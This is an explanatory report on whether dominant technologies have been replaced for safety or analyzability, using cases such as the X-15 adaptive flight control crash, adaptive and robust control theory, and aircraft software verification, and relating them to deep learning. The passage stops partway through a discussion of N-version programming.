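# When dominant technologies were replaced for safety or reliability, and what the cases imply for deep learning

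## The question and the terms it needs

Most technologies that disappear lose to something cheaper or better. People less often give up a working technology because they cannot tell how it will behave in new conditions. Whether this has happened, and what made it possible, has become a practical question in artificial intelligence. Today's leading AI systems come from deep learning, in which engineers adjust the numerical weights of a large neural network until its outputs fit a body of data, rather than writing the rules the system follows. Some people who worry about advanced AI want to replace deep learning with a different method, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has called for AI that is safe by construction. An obvious reply is that industries do not abandon working methods for such reasons.

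We can test that reply against history. Has a technology that worked, but that its makers poorly understood, ever been replaced by another because they could analyse the new one? The reason for a replacement is hard to establish, because the new technology may be both cheaper and easier to analyse. If buyers chose it for its price, the case is weak evidence. Eight episodes bear on the question. They concern flight control, aircraft software, metal fatigue, programming languages, voting machines, cryptography, nuclear reactors, and the competition in medicine and weather forecasting between learned models and models that people understand.

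### Definitions

A *dominant paradigm* is the way of building something that most practitioners take for granted at a given time, including its tools, training and rules of thumb. For example, timber framing is the dominant paradigm for American houses. Lumber yards stock the standard stud, apprentices learn the standard spacing, and building codes are based on both. Writers on technology adapted the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn's account of science. *Cold numbers* (De Liso, Filatrella et al., 2019) explains that these writers use it for a shared basis of practice, not merely a device. A firm can replace a device in a year, but retraining everyone who builds, repairs and inspects it takes much longer.

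*Displacement* means that a dominant paradigm loses most new work, or most use, to another, as film photography did to digital cameras. In *partial displacement* it loses only some tasks, as when the microwave oven took over reheating but not roasting. The pace varies a good deal. *A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption* (2026) distinguishes rapid replacement, long coexistence, and a blockage that lasts for years and then suddenly ends. Its simulated users can also use both technologies at once. The model omits prices, infrastructure and strategic investment, so it is more useful for describing patterns of displacement than for explaining a particular case.

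A system is *analyzable* if people can work out from its design, within stated assumptions, how it will behave in untested conditions. A carpenter who knows a shelf's span, thickness and stiffness can calculate how far it will sag under an untested load, assuming the wood is sound. The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions hold. Air, for example, stops behaving as a perfect gas beyond about five times the speed of sound, so engineers cannot simply extend results from slower flight (Conesa, 1998, *Organizational Dynamics and the Evolutionary Dilemma between Diversity and Standardization*).

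An *opaque* system works in the cases where it has been tried, but we can't predict from its design how it will behave in others. A cake recipe that has never failed in one kitchen is opaque to a cook who moves to a mountain town, because she has to bake the cake to find out whether the recipe still works. Most technologies fall somewhere between analyzable and opaque, and we may be able to predict a machine's strength from its design but not how it will wear.

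A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. For the traffic lights at a crossroads, it might require that the two roads never show green at the same time. *Formal verification* is mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a system meets its specification. If an engineer watches the lights for a month and sees no clash, she has tested them. To verify them formally, she could list every state the controller can reach and prove that none of them shows two greens. The proof applies even to nights and power cuts that nobody observed, provided the mathematical description of the controller matches the real one. But it only shows that the lights meet the specification. Lights stuck on red in all directions would meet this one, so a usable specification must also require that each road gets a turn at green.

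Deep learning is considered opaque even though developers can see every part of a model. A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, passes them through simple functions and repeats this over many layers. During training, a program measures the error on each batch of examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The finished model may contain many billions of weights. Anyone who has the file can read each one and recompute any output exactly. But nobody can derive from the weights how a large model will act on inputs unlike the ones its developers tried. Mathematicians can prove narrow facts about some networks, for instance that small changes to a given picture will not alter its label. No such proof exists for the general behaviour of a large language model, and there is no complete specification of what that behaviour should be. Developers therefore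 depend heavily on testing, which covers only a sample of what a model might do.

### Replacing, safeguarding and analysing

People who distrust an opaque technology don't have to get rid of it. Suppose a county has an old stone bridge for which no calculations survive. The county can replace it with a steel bridge whose strength an engineer can compute. It can keep the stone bridge, post a weight limit and fit sensors that close the road if the arch moves. Or engineers can drill cores, measure the stones and model the loads, which would make the existing bridge analyzable.

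All of these may make the crossing safer, but only the steel bridge is a displacement. The distinction is easy to miss in practice because a single accident often prompts a mix of these responses, and because an industry may describe a new safeguard as a new approach. It also affects what we can infer about deep learning. If industries have usually responded to opacity with weight limits and sensors, their history supports monitoring AI systems over replacing them. If they learned to analyse what they already had, it supports research into how neural networks work internally, which would remove much of the reason for a replacement if it succeeded.

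### Presumptive anomaly

The historian Edward Constant argued that people may look for a replacement before the existing technology has failed. He used the term *presumptive anomaly* for a theoretical reason to expect that a technology which still works will fail under future conditions, or that a radically different one will do much better. In a passage that De Liso and colleagues quote, he wrote, "No functional failure exists; an anomaly is presumed to exist."

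His example was the turbojet. Between the mid-1920s and the mid-1940s the piston engine and propeller were a great success. By De Liso and colleagues' figures, engine power rose from 350 to 3,500 horsepower and aircraft speed from 200 to 400 miles per hour. Yet aerodynamicists could already see trouble well above those speeds. A propeller tip moves forward with the aircraft and also round the shaft, so it meets the air at a speed of

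√(forward speed² + rotational speed²).

Propeller tips approach the speed of sound long before the aircraft does, because they circle as well as move forward. If an aircraft flies at 400 miles per hour and its propeller tips circle at 600, the tips meet the air at about 720, which is faster than sound in the cold air at 30,000 feet. Designers had been able to treat air as incompressible, like water, but that approximation fails near the speed of sound. James Hansen's chapter *Exploring Unknown Technology* describes a sharp rise in drag and a loss of lift there, for both wings and propellers.

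There was also a theoretical case against the jet. In 1923 the physicist Edgar Buckingham calculated in *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes* that at 250 miles per hour a jet would need about four times as much fuel as a propeller for the same useful power. His figures showed the gap narrowing as speed increased, but 250 was as fast as anyone then planned to fly. He also assumed a compressor driven by a piston motor, a much clumsier machine than the later turbojet. American government researchers accepted his conclusion into the 1930s, according to *Exploring Unknown Technology*, and none of them ordered a recalculation for 500 miles per hour until 1939. By then Frank Whittle had run a jet engine on the bench in Britain, and that August, in Germany, Hans von Ohain's engine powered the first jet flight.

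Historians disagree about how much the propeller's limits influenced these two inventors. Virginia Dawson, in a laboratory history that NASA (2023) has put online, finds little evidence that the problem at the propeller tips influenced either man. She thinks the turbine attracted them because it was a simple engine suited to flight, and that coming from outside the tradition of automobile engines helped them. Hansen gives more of the credit to aerodynamicists. Whittle's 1928 thesis, written when he was an air force cadet, supports a view between these two. He imagined flying at more than 500 miles per hour in the stratosphere at a time when, according to IMechE's *Dawn of the jet age*, British fighters reached 150. He also foresaw a limit for the old engines, but according to HistoryNet, it was the loss of efficiency of piston engines and propellers in the thin air at high altitude. That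 limit still fits Constant's definition, though it doesn't quite match his account of the propeller tips.

The turbojet is good evidence that theory can start the replacement of a dominant technology before that technology fails. But its inventors wanted speed and a better engine, so the case gives little support to the idea that a wish for safety or understanding can start one. In one respect their successors ended up with less understanding, because for decades designers of jet compressors had to treat the rows of blades as black boxes and rely on measured results.

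A predicted limit may also fail to arrive in time. From 1964 to 1983 IBM worked on a computer made of superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when very cold. Ordinary chips were improving quickly, but IBM's engineers expected heat to stop them. De Liso and colleagues cite a 1980 estimate that a fast conventional mainframe would give off about 20 kilowatts of heat, far too much to remove from tightly packed circuits, while a superconducting one would give off less than 10 watts. Chipmakers kept finding ways round the supposed limits, and IBM gave up after spending about $300 million. De Liso and colleagues judge that the bet was reasonable when IBM made it, but perhaps thirty-five years too early.

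### Lock-in

*Lock-in*, the opposite difficulty, occurs when a technology keeps its lead because of earlier adoption and investment, even if a rival might be better. The standard model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). It rests on *increasing returns*, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, where a line gains more from a gauge that its neighbours also use.

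In its simplest form the model has two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of customer, who arrive one at a time in random order. One kind naturally prefers A and the other prefers B. Let *a* and *b* be the benefits that an A-lover would get from each technology if nobody else used it, let *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> be the numbers of earlier adopters, and let *r* be the extra benefit that each of them brings. An A-lover then chooses A as long as

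*a* + *r n*<sub>A</sub> > *b* + *r n*<sub>B</sub>,

which is the same as saying that B's lead, *n*<sub>B</sub> − *n*<sub>A</sub>, is smaller than (*a* − *b*)/*r*. If the natural preference is worth 10 units and each earlier adopter adds 0.1, the threshold is a lead of 100. Past that point even the A-lovers buy B, every new sale widens the gap, and A never recovers. A similar threshold exists on the other side. Before either is crossed, the lead drifts up and down with the accident of who arrives next, and in a market that continues long enough it will cross one of them.

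The better technology can lose in this process. Even if B would improve more than A with heavy use, too few people may choose it early on. Arthur concludes that the outcome is hard to predict, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily change it. Customers' expectations can make the problem worse, because people who foresee a winner have a reason to adopt it sooner. Economists have described the history of nuclear reactors in similar terms.

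Critics think the idea of lock-in is used to explain too much. An essay on path dependence at FindLaw applies the term only when a superior alternative exists, people know about it, and switching would not cost much. By that standard, an industry makes no mistake by keeping an old technology when conversion would be ruinously expensive. The objection is a useful check on claims that some safer design "should" have won. It is less decisive when the people who choose a technology are not the ones its failures hurt, because a switch that seems too expensive to a manufacturer may cost the public little.

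### What to ask of each case

These ideas suggest what to ask about each case. The first questions are what exactly was replaced, and whether anything had visibly failed or people acted on a prediction. Another is whether a replacement was ready, since even the best argument against a technology achieves little when there is no alternative to buy. It also matters whether anyone could compel the change, such as a regulator that controls *certification* (the formal acceptance that a product may be used, given the evidence supplied), a legislature, or a customer too large to refuse. The cost and duration of the change show whether a similar one could happen fast enough elsewhere. The turbojet and the IBM computer, neither of which was a case about safety, show how much the answers can differ.

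| Question | Turbojet | IBM's superconducting computer |
|---|---|---|
| What lost its place? | Piston engines in fast aircraft; propellers survive on slower ones | Nothing |
| What had failed? | Nothing when Whittle began | Nothing; engineers expected overheating |
| Was a replacement ready? | No; inventors had to develop it | No; only components and prototypes |
| Who could compel the change? | Air forces, as wartime buyers | Nobody outside IBM |
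| What did it cost? | Among other things, most of a new US piston-engine laboratory's facilities, obsolete by 1945 (NASA) | About $300 million (De Liso and colleagues) |
| How long did it take? | Eleven years from Whittle's thesis to the first jet flight | Nineteen years, then cancellation |

This report includes the IBM column because a history made only of successes would be misleading. Scholars study successful innovations far more often than failed ones, as De Liso and colleagues remark. If every completed displacement had a strong regulator behind it, we still could not call the regulator decisive without checking whether the failed attempts had strong regulators too. The report also needs reversals, where users return tasks from an analyzable method to an opaque one, because they show which benefits users value more than understanding.

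Failed challengers can also affect the technology they tried to replace. De Liso and colleagues describe a "sailing-ship effect", in which a new rival prompts the makers of the old technology to improve it. They raise the possibility, but do not establish, that IBM's project had this effect on the chip industry. If the threat of replacement can make the incumbent safer, some attempts that failed to displace it may still have achieved part of what their supporters wanted.

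## Self-adjusting flight control after the X-15 crash

In the 1960s NASA and the US Air Force flew three X-15 rocket planes, one of which had a flight control system that adjusted its own settings in the air. The system worked for almost six years, although nobody had proved that it would stay stable in conditions the pilots had not yet met. In 1967 it contributed to a fatal crash. Over the following decades control engineers learned to prove that such systems were stable. This is a weaker example of people replacing an opaque method with an analyzable one than it first appears, because self-adjusting control was never dominant in aviation and the early proofs rested on assumptions that real machines often violate.

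### Feedback, gain and instability

A *feedback* controller measures the result of its actions and corrects any difference from what the operator asked for. Its *gain* is the size of the correction for each unit of error. Suppose an aircraft's nose is 8 degrees too high, and once a second a device measures the error and moves the nose back by the error times the gain. With a gain of 0.5, the error shrinks steadily (8, 4, 2, 1). With a gain of 1.5, every correction overshoots, but the swings shrink (8, −4, 2, −1). With a gain of 2.5, the swings grow (8, −12, 18, −27), which is called *instability*. The limit in this example is a gain of 2, and engineers call the gap between the gain in use and the limit the *gain margin*. Real controllers measure continuously, but sensors, motors and tail surfaces take time to respond, and that delay has much the same effect as the one-second wait.

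Designers want a high gain because it removes errors quickly, but the highest safe gain depends on airspeed and air density. A tail surface turned by one degree pushes much harder at high speed in dense air than at the edge of space, so a gain that makes the aircraft sluggish at the edge of space may make it unstable at high speed in dense air.

The X-15 flew through both extremes within minutes. A B-52 released it at about 45,000 feet, its rocket engine carried it as high as 354,200 feet, and it then glided back to land. Free flight lasted about 12 minutes on average. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the pressure of the oncoming air ranged from practically nothing to 1,889 pounds per square foot. The usual remedy is a *gain schedule*, in which engineers work out a suitable gain for each combination of speed and altitude, and the aircraft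 looks it up in flight. This requires good aerodynamic data and reliable air measurements, both hard to get for a new kind of aircraft.

### How the MH-96 set its gains

The Minneapolis company Honeywell built a controller, the MH-96, that needed no schedule. It worked in four steps.

1. A circuit converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation. This approached the pilot's command gradually, with a time constant of half a second in pitch (nose up or down) and a third of a second in roll.
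2. Gyroscopes measured the actual rate, and the controller subtracted it from the desired one.
3. The controller multiplied this error by a variable gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly.
4. A further circuit, the gain changer, measured any oscillation near the frequency at which the loop would first become unstable. It raised the gain while the oscillation was below a fixed threshold and lowered it when the oscillation was above.

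Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the signal that drove the gain changer as

*y* = |*G*<sub>f</sub> *δ*| − *k*<sub>set</sub>,

where *δ* is the controller's output, *G*<sub>f</sub> is a filter that passes only frequencies near the dangerous one, and *k*<sub>set</sub> is the threshold. A negative *y* raised the gain and a positive *y* lowered it. The MH-96 therefore kept the aircraft close to instability on purpose. Two NASA engineers, Thompson and Welsh (1970), in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, give the design aim as a gain margin of nearly zero, which provided the highest usable gain at all times.

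The MH-96 spared engineers from designing a gain schedule and did not require accurate advance knowledge of the aerodynamics. On a ground simulator, NASA staff altered two basic stability properties of the X-15 until nobody could fly it unaided, and the MH-96 still gave acceptable handling. The hardware was also dependable. In 65 flights, it had two lasting failures that affected performance. Pilots generally rated the aircraft at least as highly as the two X-15s with fixed gains. Its advantage was clearest during reentry, when the high gain damped out oscillations before the air thickened. One pilot wrote that it left time for "sightseeing". In other phases of flight the ratings differed little, and Thompson and Welsh concluded that adaptive systems had brought no substantial improvement in handling.

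The gain changer was vulnerable because it relied on a single signal. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements all contain some motion near the critical frequency, so they could lower the gain when there was no danger. In the opposite and worse error, a very large signal could push the electronics to their limit and mask the oscillation that should have lowered the gain, which then climbed past the critical value. Because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, a violent oscillation in pitch left them unable to control roll. NASA describes two flights on which the pilot briefly lost roll control in this way.

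### The crash of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams flew the aircraft on its 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, puts his release from the B-52 at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began to arc and sent electrical noise through the aircraft. NASA has since explained that the motor was a commercial part with a high-voltage component its users did not know about. The experiment had flown before without trouble, but only at lower altitudes.

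The noise lowered the MH-96's gains. This would hardly have mattered in dense air, but the X-15 steered with small rockets, called reaction controls, where the air was too thin for its tail to work. To save fuel, the MH-96 turned these rockets on when the average gain reached 90 per cent and off when it fell to 60 per cent. Because the gains were low, the rockets were off for most of the flight above the atmosphere, and nothing in the cockpit showed Adams this.

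He had also switched his main attitude instrument to a second mode, which pilots used only occasionally. Barshi and colleagues think he later read it as though it were in the normal mode. He turned the aircraft steadily away from its heading while ground controllers told him it looked "real good". According to Thompson and Welsh, the aircraft was pointing at right angles to its direction of travel at about 240,000 feet, and it began to spin at nearly five times the speed of sound.

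The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, upside down and diving. During the spin, the large signals had driven the gains to their maximum. As the air thickened, the tail became more effective and the pitch gain should have fallen, but the same masking kept it high. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, in a self-sustaining oscillation called a *limit cycle*. Adams could no longer control pitch or roll. At 10:34:54, less than five minutes after release, the aircraft began to break up, and he was killed.

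### How far the controller was to blame

Four decades later, Dydek and colleagues rebuilt the aircraft and the MH-96 in a computer simulation. They modelled the electrical fault as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, paused at about 15 degrees, then spun and developed a limit cycle, much as the real one had. Adams had recovered from his spin, but the simulated aircraft did not. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that has a proof of stability, the aircraft completed the same flight despite the fault. They blame the MH-96's lack of such a proof, and write that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with modern methods.

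That is more than the simulation supports. The new controller's designers assumed the 80 per cent loss, and they had designed the controller for exactly that kind of loss. They simulated the pilot with an automatic program, so they could not include a misread instrument. They worked from radio transcripts, whereas Thompson and Welsh had flight recordings and describe a different route to the spin, through low gains and inactive reaction controls. The new controller was also less convenient than the MH-96. Its designers calculated gains at ten points along the planned flight, and in a later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), they describe the design as gain-scheduled. Their proof required an aerodynamic model, which the MH-96's designers had not needed.

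The NASA-linked reconstruction identifies a wider range of causes. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) examines failures of electrical power and instruments as well as flight control, and argues that these strongly affected the pilot's decisions. Barshi and colleagues name the arcing as the trigger. They fault the aircraft's design and the ground controllers for not alerting Adams, and judge that he would very likely have survived if the controllers had aborted the mission when malfunctions appeared. But they also conclude that oscillations induced by the MH-96 destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams would probably have prevented them if he had disengaged the system when he took manual control, as he was supposed to.

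These accounts explain different stages of the accident, so they conflict less than they seem to. The MH-96 was one of several causes of the spin and the direct cause of the break-up. Thompson and Welsh reached a similar verdict in 1970, writing that the loss had other causes too, but that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", since in theory it should have handled such practical complications.

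The immediate response consisted mainly of safeguards. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the accident board recommended a heading display in the control room and medical screening of pilots for vertigo. The X-15 programme made eight more flights. Thompson and Welsh advised designers to choose an adaptive system only if it had distinct advantages over a simpler one. Aircraft makers who took this advice had a proven alternative in fixed gains, since the X-15s that used them had handled well at speeds above Mach 6, and a few preset gain levels could cover a wider range. Thompson and Welsh also noted that some operational aircraft were already flying with adaptive control, and doubted whether these needed it. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the crash the only aerospace accident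 to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control, but we can't calculate an accident rate without knowing how many such vehicles there were and how many flights they made.

### From the MIT rule to proofs of stability

Adaptive control had a second line of development, which was more mathematical from the start. In 1958 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed what became known as the MIT rule. The controller compares the output of the real process with that of a *reference model*, a set of equations for the desired behaviour. If *e* is the difference between them and *θ* is an adjustable setting, the rule is

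d*θ*/d*t* = −*k e* (∂*e*/∂*θ*),

where *k* sets the speed of adjustment. The product *e* (∂*e*/∂*θ*) is the slope of ½*e*², so the rule always moves *θ* in the direction that should reduce the squared error. This is gradient descent. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, point out that researchers in pattern recognition were using the same idea at about the same time, in work that helped lead to neural networks.

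The MIT rule can make a system unstable, especially when there is a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting, because the rule then keeps acting on an error that the last adjustment has already corrected. Large commands can make this worse. When *θ* simply multiplies the command, both *e* and its slope grow in proportion to the command, so doubling the command makes the adjustment four times as fast. A controller that settles after gentle manoeuvres may therefore oscillate after violent ones.

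In the 1960s researchers began to derive adjustment rules from a stability proof, using a method developed by the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The designer looks for a quantity *V* that, like the energy of a pendulum with friction, is zero in the desired state, positive everywhere else, and never increases. If the designer finds one, the system's deviation from the desired state cannot grow without limit.

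Consider a process d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *u*, where *x* is an error that should be zero, *u* is the control and *a* is an unknown constant. If *a* is positive, the error grows when left alone. Let the controller apply *u* = −*θx*. Any *θ* larger than *a* would work, but we don't know *a*. Write *θ*\* for the adequate but unknown value *a* + 1, and let

*V* = ½*x*² + (*θ* − *θ*\*)²/2*k*.

Differentiating gives

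d*V*/d*t* = −*x*² + (*θ* − *θ*\*)[(1/*k*)(d*θ*/d*t*) − *x*²].

If we adjust the gain by the rule d*θ*/d*t* = *kx*², the bracket is zero for any value of *a*, and d*V*/d*t* = −*x*². So *V* never rises, *θ* stays bounded and the error tends to zero. This proves that the controller stabilises the process even though nobody knows its key constant.

In 1982 Rohrs and colleagues unsettled the field by showing that the standard adaptive rules, including those with Lyapunov proofs, could fail under small disturbances and *unmodelled dynamics*, meaning lags, vibrations and other behaviour that the designer's equations leave out. The proofs were mathematically correct, but their assumptions did not hold for real equipment.

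The example above has the same flaw. Its gain *θ* can only rise, because *kx*² is never negative. Sensor noise keeps the measured error away from zero, so *θ* keeps rising for as long as the system runs. This does no harm within the model, where every gain above *a* is stable. But suppose that *a* is 1 and that the control signal passes through two lags of a tenth of a second each, which the designer left out of the model because they seemed too small to matter. The system is then stable only when *θ* is between 1 and 16.2. The gain eventually exceeds the upper limit and the system becomes unstable, possibly after working well for a long time.

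Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two main ways researchers repaired the theory. Some required the commands to vary enough for the controller to keep learning the right settings, a condition called *persistent excitation*. Others modified the adjustment rule. In the example, we could use d*θ*/d*t* = *kx*² − *cθ* with a small constant *c*, so that the gain falls again when the error is small. This leaves a slight error that never quite disappears. The controller that Dydek and colleagues tried on the simulated X-15 has a related limit on its settings, and it also ignores any error caused by a tail surface reaching the end of its travel. The newer proofs cover a wider range of conditions, but engineers still have to state the limits in advance.

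### An optimal controller with almost no margin

*Optimal control*, which theorists had been developing since about 1959, had similar trouble. The designer specifies a model of the process and a measure of poor performance, then calculates the controller that minimizes that measure. The leading version, LQG, uses a *Kalman filter* to estimate quantities that the sensors don't measure directly from the model and noisy measurements. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Editorial*, recall that early applications were disappointing. In one classified study, an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas.

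In the mid-1970s researchers at MIT found a reassuring result for the case in which sensors measure everything and the controller needs no filter. Such a controller remains stable if the strength of its control falls by half or rises by any amount. In 1978 John Doyle showed by a small example that no such guarantee survives once the filter is added. His process has two variables:

d*x*₁/d*t* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *w*

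d*x*₂/d*t* = *x*₂ + *mu* + *w*.

Here *u* is the control, *w* is a random disturbance and *m* is the true strength of the control, which the designer believes to be 1. The only measurement is *x*₁ plus noise. The designer chooses *q*, the penalty on deviations relative to control effort, and *σ*, the assumed intensity of the disturbance relative to the measurement noise. The optimal controller multiplies the sum of the two estimates by *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*), and the filter corrects its estimates with a gain of *d* = 2 + √(4 + *σ*).

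For the whole system to be stable, the quantity 1 + (1 − *m*)*df* must be positive, which means that

*m* < 1 + 1/(*df*).

If *q* and *σ* are both 1, then *d* and *f* are both about 4.24, their product is about 17.9, and *m* must stay below 1.056. The system becomes unstable if the control is 6 per cent stronger than the designer believed, or about 8 per cent weaker. Other choices of *q* and *σ* hardly help, because *d* and *f* are always greater than 4 and so the margin against a stronger control can never exceed one sixteenth. If the designer assumes very large disturbances, that margin falls towards zero.

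The cause is that the filter computes its estimates with *m* = 1 and the controller acts on those estimates. The designer can write down every equation and derive every number, so nothing in this system is opaque. The controller is the best possible one for the process in the model, but it fails on a process that differs from the model by a few per cent because the designer's calculations did not allow for such a difference.

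The example is somewhat artificial, because one disturbance enters both equations equally. If it entered only the second, a designer could recover generous margins by deliberately overstating its size. Still, Safonov and Fan describe a rapid shift in the field's priorities from the mid-1970s, from optimality towards *robustness*, the ability to remain stable when the process differs from the model. Designers began to specify how wrong the model might be and to prove stability across that whole range. Even a proof of robustness covers only the equations, so regulators who certify flight software need separate evidence that the program implements them correctly.

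### What industry uses

It would be natural to expect that controllers derived from models have by now displaced those that engineers tune by hand. The obvious test is the fate of the *PID controller*, the standard simple design. Its output is a sum of three terms:

*u* = *K*<sub>P</sub>*e* + *K*<sub>I</sub>∫*e* d*t* + *K*<sub>D</sub>(d*e*/d*t*).

In a car's cruise control, *e* is the shortfall in speed. The *proportional* term presses the accelerator harder when the car is further below its set speed. On a long hill, that term alone leaves the car a little slow, because it presses only while there is a shortfall. The *integral* term adds up the shortfall over time and presses harder until the car reaches its set speed. The *derivative* term responds to how fast the shortfall is changing, and eases off before the car overshoots. An engineer can find the three constants by trial and error,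 without any model. On Doyle's process, a PID controller tuned by a standard rule tolerates control strength falling to a third of its nominal value or rising by any amount, but it tolerates less delay than the optimal controller.

In 2018 the Industry Committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) asked its roughly 80 members, most of them from industry, how much impact various control methods had had. IFAC published the results in 2019.

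| Method | Respondents who saw high impact | Respondents who expected high impact in five years |
|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 78% |
| Model-predictive control | 62% | 85% |
| Robust control | 26% | 42% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 44% |

In *model-predictive control*, a computer uses a model to predict how the process will respond over a short period, chooses the best sequence of actions, carries out the first, and then repeats the calculation. It is the clearest success for model-based methods in this table. In 2018 the respondents expected it to overtake PID control by about 2023, but their forecast can't show that it did. The committee regretted that adaptive and robust control, which it counted among the "crown jewels" of control theory, had had so little effect. About 30 to 35 per cent of the aerospace respondents saw high impact from robust, adaptive and nonlinear control, compared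 with about 10 per cent of those from process industries such as chemicals.

The survey therefore does not support the idea that model-based control had displaced PID control by 2018. At most, it had done so in tasks where prediction was worth the effort of building a model. The evidence is limited because IFAC asked a small group of committee members for their opinions and did not count controllers in use. A plant can also use both methods at once, and engineers may use a model to choose a PID controller's constants, so PID control is not the same as tuning by trial and error. Still, the committee members would hardly have rated PID control above every other method if analysis had made it obsolete.

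### Adaptive control on the Space Launch System

NASA returned to adaptive control for the Space Launch System, the large rocket it built to carry the Orion crew capsule. Its engineers gave the rocket an ordinary fixed-gain controller and added a feature called adaptive augmenting control, which increases the response when the rocket departs too far from its intended attitude and reduces it when oscillations appear at undesirable frequencies. This reduction resembles the work of the MH-96's gain changer. But the adjustment only supplements a controller that engineers had already designed by conventional means, and they kept the added algorithm simple enough to relate its behaviour to classical stability margins.

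NASA accepted the extra complexity for the sake of safety. A review of launch vehicle failures between 1990 and 2002 suggested that better guidance and control might have mitigated more than 40 per cent of the failures that began with some other malfunction. A fixed-gain controller works well if the rocket behaves as expected, but an adaptive one may save the rocket when something else has broken.

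NASA commissioned its new study of the X-15 accident alongside this work. The investigators explained the limit cycle using *describing function analysis*, an early twentieth-century technique that approximates how a system with saturation or other irregularities responds to a steady oscillation. Jeb Orr, one of the investigators, said that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the case that destroyed the X-15. In 2013 NASA tested the rocket's control software on an F/A-18 jet programmed to respond like the much larger rocket. The jet flew more than 100 simulated launch trajectories, some with extreme faults.

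## Aircraft software, from testing to proof

Pilots once moved the control surfaces on an airliner's wings and tail through cables, rods and hydraulic valves, whose behaviour engineers could calculate. In 1988 the Airbus A320 entered service with digital *fly-by-wire*, in which the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which control how far most of the surfaces move. Boeing followed with the 777 in 1995. Airlines now had to worry about mistakes in flight control software. The industry had moved away from a technology it could analyse, which is an awkward precedent for anyone who hopes that industries move towards such technologies.

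A steel cable that holds 500 pounds and 1,000 pounds will also hold 700, but a program that works correctly for 500 and 1,000 can still be wrong for 700. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that software fails on particular combinations of events rather than under excessive stress, so a designer can't give it a safety margin as she would by thickening a cable. They doubt that returning to hardware would help much, since hardware that did the same job might be just as complicated. The old controls were easier to analyse partly because they did less than the software.

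Manufacturers wanted the extra functions. Computers save weight and can block dangerous commands. On the A320, for example, they stop the pilot from banking more steeply than 67 degrees. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, described how digital systems at first copied the analog ones they replaced, and how cheap computing power then encouraged larger programs with more errors. Butler and Finelli thought the attractions of computers had drawn attention away from serious safety concerns.

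### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

For airliners, regulators usually require that each catastrophic failure condition occur less than once per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at that rate, if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, there is roughly a 10 per cent chance that one of them will suffer a given failure. The limit is not too strict, because an airliner has many critical systems and each adds to the risk.

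Suppose a system fails at a constant rate *λ* per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e<sup>−*λt*</sup>. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below *λ*, we need a run so long that a system failing at that rate would have had only a 5 per cent chance of surviving it:

e<sup>−*λt*</sup> = 0.05, so *t* = 2.996/*λ*.

With *λ* at one in a billion, *t* is about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, and a single failure in that time would invalidate the result. All the world's jet airliners together would take 50 years to fly that many hours at 60 million hours a year, which is roughly the scale of recent traffic.

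Even then the calculation holds only under strict conditions, which Ladkin (2015) sets out in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. The inputs during the test must have the same distribution as those in later use, and the testers must detect every failure. He describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. No amount of testing without a jammer would have revealed this dependence.

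Butler and Finelli considered a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Seeing a single failure would take over a million years with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units. They also examined a popular shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug as they find it, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. In one experimental program, removing the first few bugs cut the failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. But on that trend, reaching the target would have required removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would have taken hundreds of thousands of years, because testing tends to find the common bugs first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

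They also give a rule for someone whose only evidence about a program is that it has run for a certain time without failing. That person should give even odds that it will run that long again without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify expecting about a thousand more, and a claim of a billion has to rest mainly on evidence other than the test. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they noted that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The weak points are then the simulator and the program that decides whether each answer is right.

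### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers could already build very reliable hardware from less reliable parts by installing three copies and using the majority output. Identical copies of a program all contain the same bugs, so in the 1970s researchers proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority answer.

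The attraction is clear from the arithmetic. If each of three programs fails on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, then at least two fail together with probability

3*p*² = 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup>.

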